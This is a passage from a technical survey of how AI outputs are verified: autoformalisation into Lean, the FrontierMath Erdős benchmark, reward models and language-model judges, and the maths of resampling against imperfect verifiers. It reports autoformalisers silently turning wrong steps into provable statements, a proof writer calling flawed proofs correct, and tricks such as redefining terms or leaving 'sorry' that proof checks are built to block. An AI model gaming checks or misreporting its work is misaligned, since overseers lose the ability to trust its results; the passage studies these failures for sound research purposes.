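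Averaged over faithful and unfaithful items, Astra's verdicts were right 93.1% of the time. But it found all the defects in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Someone who corrected only the reported defects would often still have an unfaithful statement.

Feng, Mao and colleagues then withheld the textbook passages. In 85 of the resulting items, the remaining text allowed two readings, and the translation was faithful under only one of them. The correct answer was that the text didn't settle whether the translation was faithful. Astra gave this answer 28.2% of the time, and usually chose one reading and gave a definite verdict instead. When the researchers stated the intended reading, Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases, so it had the mathematical knowledge it needed.

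People also miss such gaps. For example, a linear algebra textbook says early on that its results hold for both real and complex numbers, but the Lean version of one result in ProofNet, an established benchmark, covered only complex numbers. Experts noticed the omission when they later reviewed the benchmark.

Cornish and colleagues avoid judges by testing how autoformalisers handle mistakes. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had marked as free of errors, and had a language model alter each one to make it wrong. An autoformaliser translated both versions, and a theorem-proving model tried to prove or disprove the translations in Lean. If the altered step became a provable statement, the autoformaliser had "silently corrected" it.

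One step assumed that 3^x = 5, and the altered version replaced 45 with 51. An autoformaliser called Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number in the original, but declared it to be a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is impossible and anything follows from it, including the false claim about 51.

All four specialised autoformalisers often corrected errors in this way, and Goedel, which handled valid steps best, was the most prone to it. Cornish and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training these systems towards correct Lean proofs. General-purpose models corrected errors much less often, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more faithful overall than any of the specialised systems. Silent correction does little harm when the goal is to build a library of theorems, but it is a serious fault when an autoformaliser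 is supposed to help Lean find errors in a model's reasoning, because Lean then checks the corrected step instead of the original and accepts it.

This test gives trustworthy evidence of failure if the altered step really was wrong, but a good score proves little. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid step into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

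### Problems that Erdős stated more than one way

Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand mathematical problems during the twentieth century, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. Some were ambiguous or unclear, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. These problems have become a popular target for AI systems, and they show that a specification can go wrong before anyone formalises it in Lean.

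On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, reported on the Lean community's online forum that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean by itself. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right before anyone got excited. Bloom joined the discussion a few hours later. The proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but he had also asked a harder version, which the proof did not appear to address.

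The problem concerns sums of distinct powers of certain whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. In the easier version, each of these numbers contributes a 1 as its zeroth power, so the list of available numbers begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. The question is whether every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from this list. It is if each number N on the list is at most one more than the sum of everything before it. The powers of 3 below N add up to at least (N − 1)/2, the powers of 4 to at least (N − 1)/3 and the powers of 7 to at least (N − 1)/6. Since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, the total is at least N − 1, so the condition holds.

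The harder version leaves out the 1s and possibly other small powers. The list might then begin 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum of its terms equals 5. The question is then whether the sums miss only finitely many whole numbers. The short argument above no longer works.

Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had posed the harder version in a 1996 paper, and the easier one appeared in two little-known problem collections the following year. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in the collections, but stressed that this was speculation. If he was right, the Lean statement matched what Erdős wrote but not what he meant. An automatic judge comparing the Lean code with the 1997 text should have approved it, so answering Buzzard's question required someone who knew the problem's history.

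With problem 480, the error was in the formal statement itself, and it allowed a trivial proof.

The Aletheia study shows how common such mismatches can be. Google DeepMind ran the agent on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Its built-in checker, which also works in ordinary language, kept 212 answers, and mathematicians gave a definite grade to 200 of them:

| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
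| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 |

About four in five of the technically correct answers therefore addressed the wrong question. Usually this happened because a technical term, such as "convolution", had more than one accepted meaning and nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's website follows. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had left something out. The website had copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia had solved it correctly, but outside experts then pointed out that the paper's formulation was flawed.

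Feng, Trinh and colleagues say that formal verification can't help with difficulties like these. They are right about proof checking, since Lean would accept a valid proof of a misread problem. But writing the statement formally requires choosing which kind of convolution is meant, which can reveal an ambiguity. *Formal Conjectures*, an open library of unsolved problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains, lists clarifying the precise meaning of conjectures among its aims.

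Google DeepMind later searched for formal proofs of statements from that library. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports solutions to nine Erdős problems, and several errors that the search exposed in existing formalisations. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say that the nine solved statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Two of the others remain open because the agent had settled only some parts or a variant.

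The answer to Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the set's share of the numbers up to N approaches as N grows. If that share never settles, the set has no exact density, but it still has an upper density (the highest level the share keeps returning to) and a lower density (the lowest). The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the claim for lower density is still open. The proofs were correct, but the answer to the question as Erdős worded it could be no, yes or unknown.

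### Who checks the question

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) writes, "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, follows this division closely. The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark, which consists of 68 Lean conjectures covering 65 problems that were open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove the conjecture or its negation.

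Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty. Where Erdős's wording could be read as several questions, he picked the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest. Fifty of the Lean statements came from *Formal Conjectures*, and Bloom selected the most representative when the library had several for a problem. An autoformaliser produced the other 18, and he reviewed each against the original.

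The checking of proofs needs no mathematician. The model works in a sealed-off computing environment, and only the text of its proof leaves it. A program called Comparator then compiles the proof separately and makes four checks:

1. The theorem must be identical to the trusted statement, so a model can't prove something that merely resembles it.
2. Every definition the statement depends on must also be identical, so a model can't redefine "prime" to make the problem easy.
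3. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out assuming the result or leaving a "sorry" in place.
4. The kernel must accept the whole proof when it runs again from the beginning.

These rules would stop many tricks that could fool a weaker check, such as a test suite. Adamczewski and Bloom say that users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox that contains the submission. They also have to trust the 68 statements. Rute (2025) warned that whenever Comparator is used, the target it compares against could be a mistranslation. For FrontierMath Erdős, the main safeguard against this is Bloom's knowledge of the problems.

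Each of five models had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others none. Since a model could succeed by either proving or disproving a statement, a careless omission like the one in version B of the extreme value theorem would have made the problem easy to solve. The 66 failures therefore suggest that few of the statements contained an easy loophole. The statements could still be unfaithful, because a mistranslated problem may be as hard as the real one.

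Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

One of Astra's five solutions settled a question from 1931 about how small N can be if n different whole numbers between 1 and N are chosen so that no two selections from them have the same sum. Powers of two work, with N equal to 2^(n−1), and slightly smaller values of N were already known to be possible. Erdős conjectured that N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra's proof shows that for any fraction, however small, some set of numbers has N below that fraction of 2^n. Bloom, the person best placed to know what the problem meant, has followed the proof and recognised it as an answer to Erdős's question. Bloom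 has also reworked the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and published a detailed sketch.

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean certifies only that statement. Problem 74 concerns infinite networks in which every finite part can be coloured with two colours, with no linked points matching, once a few links are removed. The number of links to remove may grow with the size of the part, but only very slowly. Erdős and his co-authors suspected that, however slow the growth, such a network could still require infinitely many colours. Astra proved that for some sufficiently slow rate of growth, three colours are always enough. The Lean theorem doesn't specify that rate. Adamczewski and Bloom read the argument and concluded that it appears to work for a rate of about log n / log log n, a stronger result that the kernel has not checked.

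## Whether learned judges respond to the task or to the look of an answer

Lean can check a formal proof and VAL can check a plan, but no comparable program can check whether an essay answers its question or whether a proof in ordinary prose is rigorous. For such tasks, engineers train a network or prompt a language model to act as the judge. The judge receives the task and the answer as text and returns a score. This design does not ensure that the score depends on the task, because a judge could do well in training by relying on what good answers usually look like.

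### How each kind of judge works

An *outcome reward model* usually starts as a language model. Engineers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then give the network many questions with attempted solutions, each with a label z that is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it isn't. If r(x, y) is the network's estimate of the probability that solution y to question x is correct, training reduces the total of

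−[z log r(x, y) + (1 − z) log(1 − r(x, y))]

over all the examples, so confident mistakes cost the most. After training, the model sees a question and a complete solution, but no answer key. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers like this for school maths problems in 2021.

A *step-level* or *process* reward model scores a solution after every step, from the question and the steps so far. Lightman and colleagues made this approach prominent in 2023. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that needing a label for every step makes it far more costly. Scores from two such models may mean different things. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) explain that Skywork's model estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, while Qwen's looks for the first wrong step. They therefore judge a whole solution by the last score when using Skywork's model and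 by the lowest score when using Qwen's.

Many reward models for general assistants learn from pairs of answers. Training widens the score gap between the answer people preferred and the one they rejected. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, note that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves this training objective unchanged. The objective only trains the model to rank answers to the same prompt, so a high score doesn't establish that even the best of them is correct.

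A *language model judge* is a model prompted with the task, the answer and grading instructions. It writes a verdict, sometimes after a long analysis, and needs no special training.

### Taking the question away

To find out how much reward models use the question, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four that judge mathematical solutions. Two were Skywork step-level models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The others were an outcome model and a step-level model built on Llama 3.1. The problems came from five collections, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad questions. Language models wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem, and the researchers scored them before and after making one of these changes:

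- removing the question
- pairing the solution with a different question
- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones
- removing the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer

Of the three changes to the question, removing it generally affected the smaller Skywork model's scores least, swapping it affected them moderately, and changing its numbers affected them most, especially on GSM8K. Cutting the solution down to its final answer changed the scores far more than removing the question did.

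The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of several solutions, 16 for each Skywork model and 8 for each Llama model. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four of the collections.

| Reward model | No selection | Question shown | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, step-level | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, step-level | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
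| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, step-level | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is internally consistent. This seriously undermines the idea that a learned verifier connects an output to its task. If a judge gives a solution nearly the same score when the question is removed, the score must come from the solution, so the judge can't be adding any of the question's meaning that the solution lacked.

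The Skywork results are weak evidence for this, because selection added at most three points even with the question, so there was little gain to lose when the question was removed. The Llama results are more informative. The outcome model's choices added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so about 30% of the benefit depended on the question. For the step-level model, about a quarter did. These losses are too large to show that the question didn't matter, although Xu and colleagues call them minor.

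A judge may also need the question less because solutions tend to repeat it. In one problem from the later study by Tiwari and colleagues, Jeff's work is 3 miles away and he walks there and back 5 times a week. The solution begins with him walking 3 miles to work and 3 miles back, which makes 6 miles a day. A judge that sees only the solution can recover most of the problem from this and check the arithmetic. But if a solution left out the return journey and answered 15 miles, it would look consistent, and a judge would need the question to find the error.

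Swapping the questions wiped out the Llama models' entire benefit, which is evidence against the idea that the models ignore the question. Xu and colleagues treat this as further evidence of a bias towards consistency, but a perfect verifier would also lose its benefit, since every solution is wrong for the new question. Similarly, when the numbers in a question change, the score of a solution to the original problem should fall a lot, because that solution is normally wrong for the new numbers. Xu and colleagues measured only how much the scores changed, not whether they rose or fell.

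### Repeating the test on other judges

Tiwari and colleagues also measured the direction of the score changes. They tested two step-level models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and the larger of the Skywork models. The table shows the average change in score, where scores range from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
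| Unrelated question substituted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Rewording hardly changed the scores that Skywork and Qwen gave, so these models aren't simply responding to particular phrases. Scores fell sharply when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. But both models penalised an unrelated question less than altered numbers, even though the solution is wrong in both cases, and Skywork penalised it no more than a missing question. The models seem better at detecting a conflicting number than a solution to a different question. It is unclear which model detects swapped questions more often. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises them and Qwen mostly doesn't, but their averages suggest the opposite.

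Reward models for general assistants respond to the prompt much more clearly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses under their own prompts and under four random ones. Depending on the model, 88% to 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance. To rule out a preference for certain prompts, they replaced the responses with one fixed reply, and the advantage disappeared. Scores also fell when the wrong prompt covered a related subject but asked for something else.

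In another test, they replaced every prompt with one generic instruction. With the real prompts, a prompt's average score had a correlation of between 0.40 and 0.58 with its average human rating. With the generic instruction, the correlation was never higher than 0.15 and in one case was slightly negative. Without the prompts, the models' scores gave almost no indication of which prompts had received good responses. This refutes any general claim that reward models can do without the question. It doesn't directly contradict Xu and colleagues, who measured how well models pick the best of several solutions to one problem. The results may differ partly because a worked solution repeats the request, while a chatbot's reply need not.

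Even so, responses contain some information about their prompts. Under the generic instruction, responses to the same prompt still received similar scores, including from two language model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both judges returned a single digit with no written analysis, so their scores don't show how a judge would behave if it reasoned first.

A small example shows a reward model responding to what an answer means. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracks one model's score through replies to "What is the capital of Italy?" The score rises sharply when "Rome" appears. It falls if the reply continues as "Rome, GA", a city in the American state of Georgia, or adds that Rome is known as the City of Love. Both continuations are fluent, so a model that scored only style would probably not have marked them down.

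Plausible mistakes in long solutions are harder to catch. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that step-level models often give high scores to steps that look right but are wrong. This bias appears both in models that output a number and in "generative" models that write out their judgement. The paper traces it partly to training data that contains too many correct steps. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) changed the structure of 4,687 chains of reasoning while preserving their final answers. Across five step-level models, some changes inflated the scores and others made them less sensitive to correctness, and the pattern varied by model.

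*LSR-Ben* (2026) tests judges on logic and science. Step-level models generally scored below 30%, much worse than on a similar test in mathematics. The best language model judge, Gemini-3.8-flash, beat the best step-level model by a wider margin than in mathematics. But both kinds of judge were markedly less accurate on solutions that contained an error than on correct ones, which means they tended to let mistakes through.

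### Learning to check without learning to solve

A judge can be useful even if it couldn't produce a correct answer itself. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. Finding one can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed route only requires confirming that each point appears once and that each consecutive pair is linked.

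*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* examines whether a network can learn the first skill without the second. It concentrates on a case where the two seem inseparable. An *implicit* reward model is a language model that scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

reward = β × ln(current probability / original probability)

Here β is a fixed positive number. Raising the reward for a correct answer makes the model more likely to write it, so one might expect a good checker of this kind to become a good solver.

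The paper proves that a model can learn to score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7, so a chance of one in a billion would stay below three in a billion. In the experiment, a language model with a billion parameters learned to tell Hamiltonian cycles from other orderings of the points. It was right on 99.3% of new pairs but couldn't produce a single correct cycle.

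The theorem shows that learning to check doesn't require learning to solve. That is a narrower claim than the common one that checking is always easier to learn. Essays and business plans have no quick test like the one for cycles. But the experiment does show that a learned judge can respond to the task. The same ordering of points can be a cycle in one network and not in another, so a judge that looked only at the answer should have done little better than chance, unless the examples contained an accidental clue.

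Another experiment from the same paper shows how easily a judge can learn the look of an answer instead of the task. Researchers trained two kinds of reward model, using the same data and starting from the same language models, to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. They then tested the models on paraphrases. Explicit models, which read a score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, ranked all of the paraphrased pairs correctly. Implicit models ranked about 2% correctly. Their reward depends on the probability of particular words, so learning to favour one way of agreeing can lower the score of another.

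### Combining many weak judges

If individual judges have different weaknesses, a group might do better than any one of them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and language model judges. A plain average works poorly because some judges are much more accurate than others. Measuring their accuracy directly would take a large set of labeled answers, so Weaver mostly infers it from how often the judges agree.

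Judges' accuracies can be estimated from how often they agree. Suppose half of all answers are correct and three judges have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, with independent errors. The first two agree when both are right (72% of the time) or both are wrong (2%), which makes 74%. By the same arithmetic, the first and third agree 58% of the time, and the second and third 56%. The accuracies can be calculated from these three rates alone, provided the judges do better than chance. Weaver applies the same idea to a larger set of judges. It turns every score into a yes or no, discards the least reliable judges and estimates the accuracy of the rest. It then picks the answer most likely to be correct given all their votes. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often the generator is right.

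The researchers tested it on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, with Llama 3.3 70B writing 100 answers to each question:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved about four fifths of the gain possible with a perfect selector. It also slightly outperformed OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 86.7% with one answer per question.

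Inferring accuracy from agreement assumes that the judges err independently once the correctness of an answer is fixed. If two of the three judges in the simplified case were copies of each other, each wrong 30% of the time, they would always agree, and the calculation would rate both as perfect. Real judges aren't exact copies, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra judge added less, which they attribute to correlated biases on hard examples. If most of the judges overlook the same misreading of a question, Weaver will treat their agreement as evidence that the answer is right. The benchmarks also have definite correct answers, so the results don't show how well the method would work on open-ended requests.

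### Written rubrics and provers that check themselves

Another way to focus a judge on the task is to give it written criteria. The judge's prompt in *IRPM* (2026), for example, lists five, including whether the response follows every explicit and implicit instruction and whether it addresses the user's core question.

Such a rubric is a specification in words, so it can cover requirements that nobody knows how to turn into a test. It may therefore come closer to the task meaning than a set of unit tests does. But a judge has to interpret phrases such as "completely correct", whereas a computer can run a unit test exactly. With a rubric, the risk comes more from the judge misreading it than from requirements it leaves out.

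*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) writes and grades proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, using a rubric with three scores. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with fatal errors scores 0. A solution that doesn't address the required problem also scores 0, so relevance to the task is part of the rubric.

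Mathematicians graded a sample of machine-written proofs, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict the grades. But the verifier could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults that justified it, so the researchers trained a second judge, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the faults were real and supported the grade. When they added its assessment to the verifier's reward, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades remained as accurate as before.

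The proof writer had the opposite weakness. When it had to write and assess a proof together, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. To encourage honest self-assessment, Shao and colleagues weighted the proof at 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment at 0.24. A writer that produces a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets 0. If it accurately describes the flaws in the same proof, it gets 0.24, and if it writes a rigorous proof and correctly says so, it gets 1.

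After several rounds of this training, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 candidate proofs, analysed each 64 times and revised the best, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

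Research problems often lack the careful wording and known solutions of competition problems. When Google DeepMind's Aletheia worked on open Erdős problems, most of the answers its own prose checker accepted were fundamentally flawed. Aletheia is a different system, so the comparison is loose, but a prose checker that succeeds on olympiad proofs may still be unreliable in research.

### Whether such a judge is external

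DeepSeekMath-V2 makes it hard to define an external verifier as a separate network. Its final prover and checker share every parameter, yet the checks improved its proofs. Two separate networks may have learned from much the same text and make the same mistakes. Reynolds's requirement of independence is more useful here, because it concerns whether the check repeats the generator's errors.

By that standard, a judge trained on the same text as the generator can be partly external. It can catch an arithmetic mistake or a missing case, because rereading a finished solution is a different task from writing it. It is much less likely to catch an error that both models learned from their training text. For example, if both misread "remove duplicates" in the same way, the judge will approve a program that the user can't use.

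A judge can be more independent if its labels come from another source. For DeepSeekMath-V2, mathematicians provided the first labels. In the last two rounds, the system labelled new proofs itself by comparing many analyses and checking the faults they listed. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but the mathematicians influenced those rounds mostly indirectly, through the rubric and the judges trained on their earlier grades.

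Labels can also come from a formal model of a task. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes step-level models trained partly on data derived from planning problems in PDDL, the language of VAL's domain files. In a review of 100 examples of ordinary written reasoning, these models more reliably flagged solutions that had set up the problem wrongly, such as by adding an unjustified constraint. A judge can't detect this kind of error from the solution alone. A hundred examples are only modest evidence that a judge can learn to compare a solution with its question if its training data requires that comparison.

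## What choosing among outputs achieves when the verifier is partial

A test suite or learned judge that sometimes accepts wrong outputs can still be useful, because a generator can keep producing candidates until one passes. Its usefulness depends on three probabilities for a given task and generator: the chance p that a candidate is correct by the task meaning, the chance a that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and the chance f that it accepts a wrong one. With a partial verifier, f is above zero whenever the generator sometimes produces the wrong outputs that the specification allows.

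### The acceptance formula

On each draw, the generator writes a correct candidate that the verifier accepts with probability pa, and a wrong candidate that it accepts with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the verifier rejects the candidate, and the next draw has the same chances as the last. The loop stops at the first acceptance, so the chance that it returns a correct output is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

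Suppose the verifier accepts every correct output (a = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). If the generator is right 20% of the time, the loop returns a correct output with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04), or about 83%. If the generator is right 1% of the time, the probability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%.

The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula. In 100 draws on the harder task, the generator has a 63% chance of writing at least one correct output, but the loop returns a correct one only 17% of the time, because it usually stops at a wrong output that passes. Drawing all 100 and picking at random among the accepted ones works no better. Allowing only a few draws lowers the success rate further. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the success rate with N draws is the formula's value times 1 − (1 − s)^N, the chance that the verifier accepts at least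 one output, where s = pa + (1 − p)f is the chance that it accepts a given output.

An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by a/f, which is 20 in this example. Odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 1, while odds of 1 to 99 become only about 1 to 5. The ratio a/f measures how informative an acceptance is about the task. If a equals f, the verdict is unrelated to correctness and accuracy stays at p. Drawing more outputs doesn't change the ratio. To be right 95% of the time on the harder task, the loop would need a verifier that accepted only about one wrong output in 1,900.

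When f = 0, the formula gives 100% for any p and a above zero, which is why the planning loop with sound critics keeps its guarantee even with a random plan generator. Rejecting correct outputs then only makes the process take longer. When f is above zero, it also lowers accuracy. If the verifier in the example rejected half of the correct outputs, the 83% would fall to 71%.

This analysis assumes that draws on the same task are independent and have the same p, a and f. This assumption matters most when someone tries to improve the verifier. Suppose they add a second check that also accepts 5% of wrong outputs. If the two checks err independently, only 0.25% of wrong outputs pass both, and accuracy on the harder task rises from 17% to 80%. If both checks accept the same wrong outputs, accuracy stays at 17%.

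Averages over many tasks can mislead too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average solve rate of 27% on problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar calculates a lower figure, 61%, from the actual solve rates, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. On those problems p is close to zero, so nearly anything an imperfect verifier accepts will be wrong.

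### What stricter tests revealed about code

Researchers have measured how often wrong programs pass the unit tests in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from 2021. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues released HumanEval+, which adds many more tests for these problems. They did the same for MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones is a false positive of the original tests.

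In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests from two coding benchmarks as the verifier and extended tests to judge whether programs were correct. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems they analysed, and 128 of the 321 from MBPP, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

One HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program picked them out but also converted each to a whole number, so 2.5 would become 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other incorrect programs that passed failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

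Accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. If a strong model's single unchecked answer is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can't catch up by trying again, even with unlimited computation. This was true of some of the weaker models when compared with GPT-4o.

The false positives, which passed only the original tests, also followed some instructions less well than correct programs did when the prompt asked for a particular naming style, comments or short lines. The tests didn't check whether programs met these requests.

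The extended tests had their own faults. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP problems where every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because of a bug in how the extended suite compared large numbers. They dropped another 43 problems across the two sets because some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Some problems are also ambiguous. In one, a program raised an error for an empty list where the tests expected an empty list back, and the problem didn't clearly require either. So although the extended suites specify the tasks better than the original tests do, a program that fails them isn't always wrong by the task meaning.

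### Why later attempts are less reliable

The formula gives the same accuracy for every attempt at a single task, but Stroebl and colleagues found that across many tasks, programs accepted on later attempts were wrong more often. Easy tasks tend to have a program accepted early, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones.

They model this with two kinds of task, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Out of 100 tasks, those values give:

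| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 56 | 11 |
| 2 | 33 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 18 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

From the third attempt on, each attempt adds more wrong programs than correct ones to those the loop has accepted. With unlimited attempts, the loop would end with about 72 correct programs and 28 wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are best, and unlimited attempts are slightly worse than one.

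In the experiments, when a wrong program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. At lower ratios, the best number depended on the model. False positives rose much more slowly with the number of attempts for the Code Llama and Command families, so many more attempts were worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also don't say what ratio of harm to benefit applies to real software. That ratio must vary greatly between a throwaway script and a login page.

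### Choosing the highest score

Reward models and many language model judges return a score, so the user can choose how strict to be. Raising the acceptance threshold lowers both a and f. The graph of a against f over all thresholds is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this curve and p together determine the accuracy of resampling on a task. The accuracy at each threshold is given by the acceptance formula, using that threshold's a and f.

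Suppose the user keeps raising the threshold, accepting fewer candidates and paying for more draws. Accuracy then approaches

rp / (rp + 1 − p)

where r is the value that a/f approaches as both shrink to zero. If the very highest scores are 20 times as common among correct outputs as among wrong ones, a generator that is right 20% of the time levels off at 83%. There is one exception. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, a strict enough threshold gives 100% accuracy after a finite average number of draws.

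A common alternative is *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues prove that it approaches the same limit as N grows. They also prove that resampling against a threshold does at least as well for the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is concave. Concavity means that a higher score never makes an output less likely to be correct.

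Early gains in accuracy are a poor guide to the limit. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2h − 1), where p is the chance that a single output is correct and h is the chance that a random correct output outscores a random wrong one. This gain depends on scores across the whole range, while the limit depends only on the highest scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that whatever accuracy a user has seen from threshold resampling up to some budget, accuracy at much larger budgets could still be 100% or 0%. If the verifier's ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall to 0%, but it could still stop improving. In their experiments, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered school arithmetic problems while larger models in the same family scored the answers. The verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at first, and a noticeable gap appeared only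 with more samples.

When the curve isn't concave, best-of-N can get worse as N grows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed this on the same arithmetic benchmark with the OASST reward model. As N increased, the chosen answers' scores kept rising while their accuracy rose and then fell. A larger sample is more likely to contain a rare wrong answer that the reward model greatly overrates, and best-of-N picks that answer.

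Huang and colleagues also ask what any method of choosing could achieve. Their bound depends on *coverage*, meaning how readily the generator produces the good outputs one hopes to select. They measure it with a coefficient C, which is larger when good outputs are rarer. If the aim is to return only correct outputs, in the proportions the generator would write them, C equals 1/p. For C of at least 16, they prove that every method has some worst case in which its expected reward falls short of the target's by at least

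¼ × √(C × ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the generator's outputs. If p is 1% and ε² is 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale where a correct answer earns 1.

Even a small average error can make a reward model's top scores unreliable. Suppose 1% of the generator's outputs are correct, and the reward model gives them the top score, but also gives it to another 1% that are wrong. If it scores all other outputs accurately, its average squared error is only 0.01, but half of the top-scoring outputs are wrong.

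Best-of-N comes close to the best possible result only if N is well chosen and no good output is too rare relative to the target. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that limits how far the chosen outputs may depart from the generator's usual ones. With this method, the score stops rising beyond a certain number of samples, and accuracy levels off instead of falling. They prove that it matches the bound up to constant factors, though it can't remove the bound.

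Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, treat selection as moving probability from the outputs a generator usually writes to the ones a user wants. With no tight limit on how far it may move, they find that sampling until acceptance falls short of perfect accuracy by

(1 − p) × (1 − p(a − f)/s)

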